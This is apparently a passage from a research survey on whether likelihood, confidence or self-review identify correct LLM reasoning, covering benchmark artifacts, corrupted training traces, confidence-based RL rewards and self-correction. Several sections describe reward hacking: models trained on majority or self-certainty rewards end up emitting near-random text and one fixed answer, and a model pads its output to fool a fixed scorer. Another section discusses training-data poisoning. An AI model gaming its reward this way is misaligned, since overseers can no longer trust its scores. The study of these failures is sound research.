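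The revision addressed a flaw in the multiple-choice format. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the question. Evans and colleagues now recommend a version with one true and one false answer per question, which removes clues such as an option that differs from all the others.

The wording of the answers still gives some clues about which are true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. It identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy without the question. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since the truthful answer to a question about a superstition is often that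 nothing happens. The counts are also consistent with the suspicion that the model Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned had, in part, simply learned to say "no".

The flaw affects rankings less. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most gave away the answer, which left 476 of 790 and lowered their classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. Across 14 open models, the ranking on the remaining pairs still had a correlation of 0.915 with the ranking on the full set. As of May 2026, the best score on one public leaderboard was 66.9%, from Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. Such a small model in first place suggests that the developers of the leading models no longer report results on the test.

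Scoring answers by total likelihood favors short ones. True answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer than false ones, which may partly explain why so many models scored below chance in 2021. The bias instead favors correct answers in the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark for made-up answers. Namjoo and colleagues report that its correct answers average 2.3 words and its false ones 11.2, so a model scored by total likelihood would look truthful even if it had learned none of the relevant facts. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date.

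### Random and consistent errors at the same rate

TruthfulQA cannot show how common a mistake has to be before a model learns it, because nobody counted how often each misconception appeared in the training text. Krestnikov generated his own training data, so he could control how often mistakes appeared. The table shows how often his smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, gave the correct solution a higher per-token likelihood than a wrong solution to the same problem, as wrong solutions became more common in the training data.

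| Wrong solutions in the data | Random errors | One false rule per problem type |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.5% | 47.2% |
| 60% | not reported | 27.8% |
| 70% | not reported | 14.7% |
| 80% | 63.8% (one run) | 9.6% |
| 90% | 59.9% | not reported |

Higher likelihood becomes a sign of error once most of the training data follows a consistent false rule. If the errors are random, likelihood is still higher for the correct solution more often than not, even when 90% of the data is wrong. Krestnikov does not count this as a preference for truth, but only the ranking matters when choosing among finished traces.

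A model with 86 million parameters followed the same pattern for random errors. When the corpus contained one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, the model ranked the correct solution first in 88.7% of comparisons. This fell to 79.4% with two wrong solutions per problem and 76.3% with four.

The type of error also changed what the models wrote. Krestnikov had them solve 500 problems by always taking the most likely next token. At 86 million parameters, the model trained on an equal mix of correct solutions and random errors got 52.8% right, and the one trained with consistent false rules got 35.5%. Random errors did less damage at all four model sizes. Multi-step arithmetic, which models of this size never got right, lowered both scores. On the other three types of problem, the averages were about 70% and 47%. The second average is close to what one would expect if the model used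 the correct rule and an equally common false one equally often.

The chess models in *Transcendence* played better than the people whose games they were trained on, and they belong with the random-error cases in this comparison. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as the removal of errors and say they have no evidence that low temperature produces new abstract reasoning. They mainly measured playing strength, not the probability the models assigned to particular bad moves.

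Deliberate poisoning, in which someone plants false text in the training data, is an extreme form of shared error. Krestnikov notes that his consistent false rules imitate it, and cites work by Souly and colleagues that found that a nearly constant number of poisoned samples is enough for an attack. That would make sense if a planted claim only has to outnumber the accurate texts on the same subject. A few dozen pages could then be enough to make a model favor a false claim about a rare disease. Krestnikov's experiments don't test this, because his false rules made up at least half of the data in every comparison.

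### Corrupted traces and what reinforcement learning repaired

Developers often train a base model on worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then use reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) put errors into the worked solutions and tested whether reinforcement learning could undo their effect. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open base model with a billion parameters, and the GSM8K word problems.

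They wanted errors that models really make. They first taught the model the layout of a trace with 50 simple sums and trained it briefly with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that Karan and Du used for comparison. From this half-trained model they collected 601 traces with wrong answers. They read 30 of these to draw up a list of six error types, and two of them then sorted the rest. The types covered 93.5% of the traces:

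- a calculation with the wrong result
- a number that appears nowhere in the problem
- the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing
- a number from the problem in the wrong place
- an unnecessary step
- a missing step

A program then inserted one error into the first or last equation of a correct solution and recalculated everything after it, so the later steps followed from the error as they would in a real mistake. In one problem, 6 students have both brown eyes and black hair. They are half of the brown-eyed students, who are two-thirds of the class. The correct solution goes from 6 × 2 = 12 to a class of 18. If the program replaces the 6 with an 8, the solution goes from 8 × 2 = 16 to a class of 24. The method worked on 6,913 of the 7,473 training solutions.

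Misra and colleagues also separated errors in the steps from errors in the answer. One version of the data had wrong steps and a wrong answer, another had wrong steps and the correct answer, and a third had correct steps and a wrong answer. They trained 361 models, one on uncorrupted data and one for each combination of six error types, two positions, these three versions and ten corruption rates from 10% to 100%.

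The main measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts is right. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the average score fell from 43.6% on clean data to 13.8% when every solution was corrupted, and the worst single model solved almost nothing. An error in the first equation did more harm than one in the last. Training on correct steps with a wrong answer did the most harm, and training on wrong steps with the correct answer did the least. That order is partly a result of the scoring, which counts only the final answer and gives no credit for correct steps.

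Reinforcement learning removed nearly all of these differences. Training every model further with GRPO on the complete, uncorrupted problem set raised the average score to about 60% at every corruption rate. The model that started from clean data reached 60.7%, and the worst of the corrupted models finished only 1.8 points lower.

The repair also worked on consistent errors. One of the six error types always swaps addition with subtraction and multiplication with division. At a corruption rate of 100%, this comes close to a single false rule that every solution follows, the kind that Krestnikov's models did not filter out. But GRPO compares each answer with the correct one, so it penalises the rule whenever it leads to a wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows what correct reference answers can repair, but it is little evidence about models that have to judge their own output. OLMo-2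 had also learned arithmetic from ordinary text before it was trained on the errors, and a few thousand bad examples may have hidden that knowledge without erasing it.

Misra and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of a trace and that reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning. To test this, they replaced the worked solutions with three-line sums, some of them nonsense, such as 655 + 115 = 26. A model fine-tuned on eight nonsense sums and then trained with GRPO scored 69.3%, higher than with the full set of correct solutions. GRPO without fine-tuning reached only 35.0%. Their scoring program accepts answers only in one exact layout, so a model that never learned the layout loses points even for correct answers.

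The advantage of nonsense sums over real solutions is less certain. Eight correct sums led to only 60.9%, and there is no obvious reason why wrong sums should teach the layout better than correct ones. Since the starting points were so similar, the gap of more than eight points may reflect how much results vary between runs. A more robust result is that almost all the sets of simple sums, correct or not, did better than every one of the 361 sets of worked solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on detailed solutions narrows what the model tries later. They also report that accuracy before reinforcement learning had practically no correlation with accuracy after it. This is partly because the 361 models' final accuracies were so close that there was little variation to predict.

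The evidence doesn't fully support the title, because Misra and colleagues measured only accuracy. They don't show whether the corrupted steps became less likely or whether the steps were valid after reinforcement learning.

### Right answers after invalid traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did check the steps. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. In the training data, each path followed a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. The log lists each cell that the algorithm considers or finishes with, its distance from the start and an estimate of its distance to the goal. Because A* follows exact rules, a program can check every line of a log that a model writes. For example, it rejects a log that goes through a wall or leads to a different path from the one the model then gives.

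Models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a correct path. A valid trace preceded 97.7% of correct paths in mazes without loops and 81.1% in mazes with randomly placed walls. This share also fell as problems became harder. In a separate experiment with less training data, it was 87.9% at familiar lengths and 51.8% on the longest problems, where the model found a correct path 16.2% of the time.

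Valmeekam and colleagues describe this as a lack of correlation between valid traces and correct answers. These percentages show that a correct path can come with an invalid trace. They don't establish a lack of correlation on their own, because that also depends on how often traces are valid when the path is wrong. The check is also strict, since one bad line makes the whole trace invalid, and longer traces have more lines that could be bad.

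The more surprising result came from models trained on swapped traces, for which Valmeekam and colleagues kept the mazes and their correct paths but gave each maze the trace from a different one. They later trained all the models further with GRPO. The table shows each model's results, in per cent, on new mazes of the type it was trained on.

| Training mazes and traces | Correct paths, before GRPO | Correct paths, after GRPO | Valid traces among correct paths, before | Valid traces among correct paths, after |
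|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, own traces | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walls, own traces | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

The models trained on swapped traces did better in both cases, although none of their correct paths came after a valid trace. A model trained on paths alone did much worse, solving 10.0% of mazes without loops. GRPO improved accuracy everywhere, but for the model trained on random walls and correct traces, the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell by almost half. This is the clearest sign in these studies that reinforcement learning can improve answers without improving the steps.

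Valmeekam and colleagues report accuracy and validity, not likelihood. But the way they built the swapped data determines what likelihood can show. They assigned the traces at random, so a trace $s$ contains no information about its maze $q$ or the correct path $a$. The training loss is then lowest when

$$p(s \mid q) = p(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(a \mid q, s) = p(a \mid q)$$

The first equation means that a valid trace is no more probable given its own maze than given any other. Likelihood measures how typical a trace is of A* in general, so it cannot identify the trace that fits this maze. The second equation means that the model does best by ignoring the trace's content and working out the path from the maze. Correct answers can therefore follow steps that are likely but invalid.

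These equations do not explain why irrelevant traces help so much. One possibility is that the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues think that consistency matters more than correctness, because accuracy fell and then recovered as they raised the share of swapped traces from none to all. This pattern fits the equations, since a model has to distinguish the swapped traces from the rest when only some are swapped, but can learn to ignore the traces when all of them are. The researchers found largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text.

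Their measurements of trace length are also relevant, because length is one reason likelihood reflects how hard a question is. When a model trained on mazes without loops solved new mazes of the same type, the length of its traces closely followed the length of the A* log, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with random walls, which it had not seen in training, the correlation was 0.02. The part of the link between likelihood and correctness that depends on length may therefore disappear on unfamiliar problems.

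### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how the link between likelihood and correctness changes with the training data's error rate when a model writes its own reasoning. Krestnikov's comparisons come closest, but he supplied both solutions, and a model's own mistakes may differ from those in its training data. Misra and colleagues varied the error rate in finer steps but did not record likelihoods.

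The missing experiment could use arithmetic or mazes, where a program can check every step. Researchers would train models from scratch on many solutions to each question, varying both the share of wrong solutions and the number of different mistakes among them. They would sample perhaps 100 reasoning traces per question at ordinary temperature, and record each trace's total and per-token likelihood, whether its answer is correct and whether its steps are valid. The questions should include some with solutions in the training data and some that are new, to separate copying from generalisation.

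When a question has only one correct derivation, how much wrong training data it takes for the correct trace to stop being the most likely one should depend on how varied the mistakes are. If every wrong trace makes the same mistake, this should happen once half of the data for that question is wrong. If the wrong traces are split evenly among 30 different mistakes, it should happen only once about 97% is wrong.

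The prediction is different when we compare traces across questions. The table shows the average log-likelihood of a sampled trace for a model that copies the data exactly, again with one correct derivation per question.

| Wrong solutions for the question | One shared mistake | 30 random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −2.39 |
| 90% | −0.33 | −3.39 |

When mistakes in the training data are random, likelihood falls steadily as the data gets worse, so it should be a good guide to which questions the model will get right. But if the wrong examples all make the same mistake, a question on which 90% of the data is wrong has the same average likelihood as one on which 90% is right. In a corpus with equal numbers of these two kinds of question, likelihood would not correlate with correctness across questions, even though each output is very probably right or very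 probably wrong.

The experiment would need only modest compute. Krestnikov ran 81 of his training runs, including the ones for his largest models, in about 45 hours on a single GPU. Researchers could also fine-tune each model, once with correct reference answers as the reward and once without, and measure the same likelihoods again. That would show whether fine-tuning makes the shared mistake less likely or only teaches the model to give a different answer after making it.

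## What happens when a model is trained on its own confidence?

Misra and colleagues undid the damage from corrupted training solutions by rewarding correct answers, which required a reference answer for every problem. Since 2025, many researchers have tried to replace reference answers with an internal reward, computed from the model's own probabilities or from votes among its samples. If confident traces are usually right, training on this reward should improve the model without labeled data. But if the training data has made a mistake likely, it should make that mistake even more likely.

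### The training loop and three rewards

The training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of questions and sample several traces for each.
2. Compute an internal reward for every trace.
3. Compare each reward with the average for the same question.
4. Make traces with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, then start again with the changed model.

With GRPO, the direction and size of the change depend on a trace's advantage:

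$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the trace's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. As with sharpening, the comparison is always between traces for the same question, so the correlation across questions doesn't help. If every trace earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

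Three internal rewards are common. The first is negative entropy, averaged over the tokens of the trace:

$$r_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

The second is self-certainty. Zhou and colleagues averaged it over the 20 likeliest tokens, but as a training reward it usually covers the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$r_{\text{sc}} = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\; p(v \mid q, s_{<t})\big)$$

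This measures how far the next-token distribution is from one that gives every token the same probability. The third reward is agreement with the majority answer $\hat a$:

$$r_{\text{maj}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the trace ends in } \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Entropy and self-certainty depend on the whole trace and give the answer no special weight. The majority reward depends only on the answer, so, like a reward for correct answers, it doesn't measure whether the steps are valid.

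### The reported gains

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained small base models on 7,500 MATH problems with self-certainty as the only reward. The table compares this method with GRPO rewarded for matching the correct answer and GRPO rewarded for matching the majority answer, all using Qwen2.5-3B. LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval are programming benchmarks, and the scores are percentages.

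| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding majority answers worked almost as well on maths as rewarding correct ones. Rewarding self-certainty led to maths scores a few points lower but clearly higher scores on programming, which the training did not include. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty generalises better because it rewards the whole reasoning trace, and they found that the model wrote longer explanations as training went on.

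The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. It initially answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so most of this gain probably came from learning to respond in the expected form.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal et al., 2025) used negative entropy and average log-probability as rewards. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits it as the first study of entropy minimisation in post-training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding low entropy improved scores on four maths benchmarks and GPQA for several model families. The gains were especially large for the Qwen2.5-Math models, partly because these often failed to follow instructions before the training and scored close to zero.

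In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the largest gains from majority voting. They trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. For each question, they took a vote among 64 traces and trained on 32 of them. The table shows the accuracy of single responses before and after training, in per cent. AMC is another mathematics competition.

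| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Some of this gain comes from less random output. Karan and Du raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 19.4 points by lowering the temperature, without any training. But Zuo and colleagues report that trained models did better than a majority vote by the original model. Training that only moved the model towards its original majority answer on each question could hardly beat that vote, so practice on some questions must have improved the answers to others.

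*No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that early in training, base models do as well or better with internal rewards as with correct answers, but that internal rewards do little for instruction-tuned models. However, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which are both instruction-tuned, improved in the table.

### A shared error over three rounds

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derive what the majority reward does to a single question. Let $p$ be the total probability of the traces that end in the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If each round of training reached the best balance between reward and penalty, the new probability would be

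$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose $e^{1/\beta} = 2$, so that each round doubles the weight of the majority answer before rescaling. The table follows two questions that the model initially gets wrong 60% of the time. On the first, all the wrong traces share one answer. On the second, they are spread evenly over 30 answers, so the correct answer is the most common one.

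| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error: wrong answer | 60.0% | 75.0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Shared error: correct answer | 40.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Varied errors: correct answer | 40.0% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 84.2% |

The average reward equals the probability of the majority answer, so it rises in every round for both questions. A developer without reference answers couldn't tell from the reward which question the model was learning to get wrong.

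With a finite sample, the correct answer occasionally wins the vote by luck. On the first question, this initially happens in about 9% of 32-trace votes, but in fewer than 0.1% once the correct answer has dropped to 25%. Each step of real training also moves the model only part of the way, so one round here represents many updates.

He et al. tested this amplification on one question at a time, though with average log-probability as the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

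### Rising reward, falling accuracy

With longer training, accuracy can fall while the reward keeps rising. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority reward and tested it on competition problems that were not in the training data. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training with correct answers, and it roughly doubled at its peak. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 hard maths problems, the peak came after 400 to 600 steps. Accuracy then dropped sharply as the reward jumped. By that point the model was writing nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

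That behaviour earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps on science questions. In its reasoning, the model correctly calculated 68.4 g for a question about preparing a sugar solution and derived the correct formula for a question about the maximum speed of a wheel. It then gave 0 as the final answer to both questions and received full reward each time.

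This collapse must come from something that spreads between questions, such as a habit of giving one particular answer whatever the question. Amplifying each question's initial majority answer can't explain it, because accuracy on the training questions would then settle at the level of the original majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single sample. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1, but they assume that each question's majority answer never changes, which is false for a model that ends up answering 0 to everything.

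The amount of training data matters for the same reason. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO. Accuracy held up with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With few problems, the model can presumably settle on one answer to each. Once its samples agree, the advantages are zero and training has little further effect. This would explain why Zuo and colleagues got good results on small benchmarks. However, if the samples agree on a wrong answer, it becomes just as fixed as a correct one.

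The collapse also differs by reward. In He and colleagues' comparison, rewarding total likelihood led to very short responses, while rewarding negative entropy or average log-probability led to repetition. Training with self-certainty or majority voting deteriorated more slowly. The researchers varied the temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty strength, but training eventually deteriorated under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

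Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, saw no such exploitation of self-certainty as long as they computed it with the current model. They may have stopped training earlier. They also report that self-certainty separated correct from incorrect responses best after training on it, but they pooled the responses to all MATH500 questions, so differences in difficulty between questions could account for much of the separation.

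Training with the original model as a fixed scorer failed after about 100 updates, because the model learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its response. Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on majority-vote answers was more stable when they took the answers from the original model once than when they updated them during training. The likely reason for the difference is that a fixed scorer's output still depends on whatever text the model writes, so the model can find text that scores well. With fixed answers, the model can earn the reward only by giving those answers. But the fixed answers still contain all the errors that the original model's responses shared.

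Shafayat and colleagues could also avoid the collapse by stopping training early, and correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to choose a good stopping point. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse too, even when they judged difficulty by how many of the model's answers agreed, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. That selection would keep a question with a very popular misconception, because the model's answers to it would mostly agree.

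How soon training collapses depends on the model. He et al. found that Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model trained further on reasoning stayed stable throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. Their votes were presumably right more often to begin with.

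### Why a higher score does not prove that the reward was informative

In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers used as rewards was correct, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC improved. The model cannot have learned this from correct answers, because training almost never rewarded them.

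Shao and colleagues (2025) reported a more extreme result in *Spurious Rewards*. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), they found that models such as Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially even with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three rewards of this kind. One gives each trace a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Another reverses the correct reward, so only wrong answers are rewarded. The third rewards agreement with a majority answer that is wrong.

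Surprisingly, rewarding traces by coin toss still affects the model. The reward is unrelated to the trace, so a trace's advantage is zero on average and the updates should cancel out. They may not cancel partly because of clipping, a GRPO rule that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above 1, so clipping never restricts its increases. Clipping therefore tends to favour tokens that are already likely, even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that random rewards with clipping mainly change the entropy of the model's output.

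If a random reward can make a model's output more predictable, it may improve scores in the same way as a lower temperature. Scores may also improve because the model has memorised benchmark answers, which almost any training might make it more likely to produce. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for the mechanism inside the model. However, it counts every question that changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, and some may have changed for other reasons. *Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes the memorisation explanation, arguing that its own training data did not overlap with the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data.

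An improvement after training on confidence is therefore weak evidence that confidence identified correct traces. A convincing test would compare the internal reward with a random one on the same model, and with the untrained model at a low temperature. Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty with random rewards, and training on the random rewards collapsed. That counts in favour of self-certainty in their setting. However, training on their entropy reward also collapsed, although other researchers report gains from such a reward.

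It is unclear how far spurious rewards work outside the Qwen family. Zuo and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues' work as a reason to test several kinds of model, and they found gains from majority voting on Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models too. Majority voting can therefore help models other than Qwen, but we can't tell from these gains whether a random reward would have produced some of the same improvement.

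### Rewarding the likelihood of a known answer

Likelihood can also serve as a reward when a reference answer is available. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, reward the reasoning steps $z$ by how likely they make the reference answer $a^\star$:

$$r_{\text{ref}} = \log p(a^\star \mid q, z)$$

This is still the model's own probability, but the model does not choose the answer being scored. Giving the same answer to every question earns a low reward if the reference answers differ. The method also works for proofs and other long answers that a program cannot easily check.

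The table shows the percentage accuracy on MATH of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the "sampled" columns, the model drew its tokens at temperature 1.

| Reward | Llama, greedy | Llama, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Qwen, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 16.6 |
| 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 | 42.7 | 41.4 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| Probability of the reference | 44.2 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 53.3 |
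| Log-probability of the reference | 43.3 | 34.7 | 56.8 | 44.2 |

All three rewards give similar accuracy with greedy decoding, but the log-probability reward gives much lower accuracy when answers are sampled. The difference comes from the logarithm. Raising the reference's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds less than 0.01 to a probability reward but 4.6 to a log-probability reward. A model trained on log-probability therefore learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer, so sampling sometimes draws a wrong one, but the model is confidently wrong much less often.

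On long proofs, the log-probability reward nearly eliminated the reasoning. Llama's reasoning before the proof shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting, and the result was no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, longer reasoning tended to make the reference answer less likely, which explains why the reasoning initially shrank. They can't fully explain why its length never recovered, as it did on problems with short answers.

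If the reference is wrong, the same formula rewards reasoning that leads to the mistake. Suppose the reference for the egg problem is 34 instead of 36. The model might give 34 a probability of 0.01 after correctly computing 6 × 8 = 48 and 48 − 12 = 36, for a reward of −4.6. It might give 34 a probability of 0.9 after writing 6 × 8 = 46, for a reward of −0.1. Training then favours the reasoning with the wrong multiplication. The method also trains the model directly to predict the reference after whatever steps it has written, so the model can learn to write 34 even after a valid calculation.

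When many references are wrong, what the model learns depends on how varied the mistakes are. Suppose 60% of the references for one type of question are wrong and the model cannot tell which. If the reward is 1 for matching the reference, the model gets the highest average reward by always giving the most common kind of answer. It therefore learns the mistake if all the wrong references share it, but learns the correct answer if they contain 30 different mistakes. With the log-probability reward, the model instead learns to give each kind of answer as often as it appears in the references, as in ordinary training on text.

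A reference answer can therefore correct a model's likely mistake only if the answer's source doesn't make the same mistake. Answers collected from the uncurated text that misled the model may well repeat the mistake.

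## Can a model find its own mistakes by rereading its work?

A model can also check its work without a reference answer by rereading a trace and revising it. It has to notice that something is wrong, find the step that went wrong, and repair it. Rereading looks promising because many mistakes are slips, in which the model draws an answer to which it gives a low probability. Suppose a model gives 48 a probability of 0.95 as the product of 6 and 8 but draws 46. When it rereads the line, its probabilities still favour 48. But if its training data has led it to give 46 a probability of 0.6, they favour the wrong answer.

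Even a model that catches some of its errors can end up no more accurate, because it may also spoil correct work. Let $a$ be the share of traces that are correct at first, $d$ the share of wrong traces that the model flags, and $f$ the share of correct traces that it flags by mistake. Let $r$ be the chance that revising a wrong trace fixes the answer, and $b$ the chance that revising a correct trace makes the answer wrong. One round of revision then changes accuracy by

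$$(1-a)\,d\,r \;-\; a\,f\,b$$

A model that starts at 80% accuracy, flags a quarter of its wrong traces and fixes half of those gains 2.5 points. If it also flags a tenth of its correct traces and spoils 30% of those, it loses 2.4 points, for a net gain of 0.1. With the same rates but a starting accuracy of 50%, it would gain almost five points overall. Locating the error matters mainly because it affects $r$, since a model that can identify the bad step can keep the good ones.

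*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues, gave an early negative answer. According to Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), the paper found that a model gives worse feedback on its own work when it isn't given the correct answers. Tsui reports that later studies attributed the problem to models being bad at detecting and locating errors.

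### The same error in the user's text and in the model's own

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have that knowledge and not use it. To tell these cases apart, Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. In one example, the error was answering 3 to the question of what 1 + 1 is. The model explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when the error was in its own response, it ended the response without correcting it.

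The test uses 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with an inserted reasoning error, and 448 solutions with errors that language models really made. Tsui measures the difference between the two conditions as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's text})}$$

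The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. If a model with that average recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message, it recovers from only about 28% of the same errors in its own text. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with thinking mode off rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, not far below its 89.4% with thinking on. In ordinary text, "Wait" usually comes before a change of mind, so adding it makes a correction likely to come next. Models seldom write it unprompted, which fits its low probability in Wang and colleagues' examples.

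However, every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that always changed its answer would look good. The results are evidence about $d$ and $r$ in the formula above, but not about $f$ and $b$. They don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

The planted errors may also be unusually easy to catch, because a model may assign low probability to another model's mistakes, whereas its own were likely enough for it to generate. When Tsui moved models' own uncorrected errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author was not enough for the rest. The models may have lacked the knowledge to detect those errors, as one would expect if the errors came from their training data.

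### What training for correction has changed

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use for fine-tuning. In four of the common collections Tsui examined, the typical response contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical response contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with maths, so the model probably learned a general habit of reconsidering.

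Reasoning models have almost no blind spot, and some do slightly better on errors in their own text than on errors in the user's message. But the blind spot is a ratio of the two recovery rates, so a model can have a small one and still miss many errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovered from 49.1% of real model errors in the user's message and 48.9% in its own text. Its blind spot was therefore only 0.5%, although about half of the errors still led to a wrong answer.

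Other researchers directly train models to correct their own mistakes. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples of corrections tends to work badly because the mistakes in the examples differ from those the model makes itself. The paper credits this finding to earlier work on SCoRe, a method that instead used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

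The 2026 method has two stages. It first trains the model to prefer a correct next step to an incorrect one. Then it shows the model a partial solution $h$ that ends in a wrong step, together with two continuations. One, $c$, points out the error and gives the corrected step. The other, $w$, carries on as if nothing had happened. The training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(c\mid h)}{\pi_0(c\mid h)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(w\mid h)}{\pi_0(w\mid h)}\right)$$

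where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the correction becomes likelier relative to carrying on.

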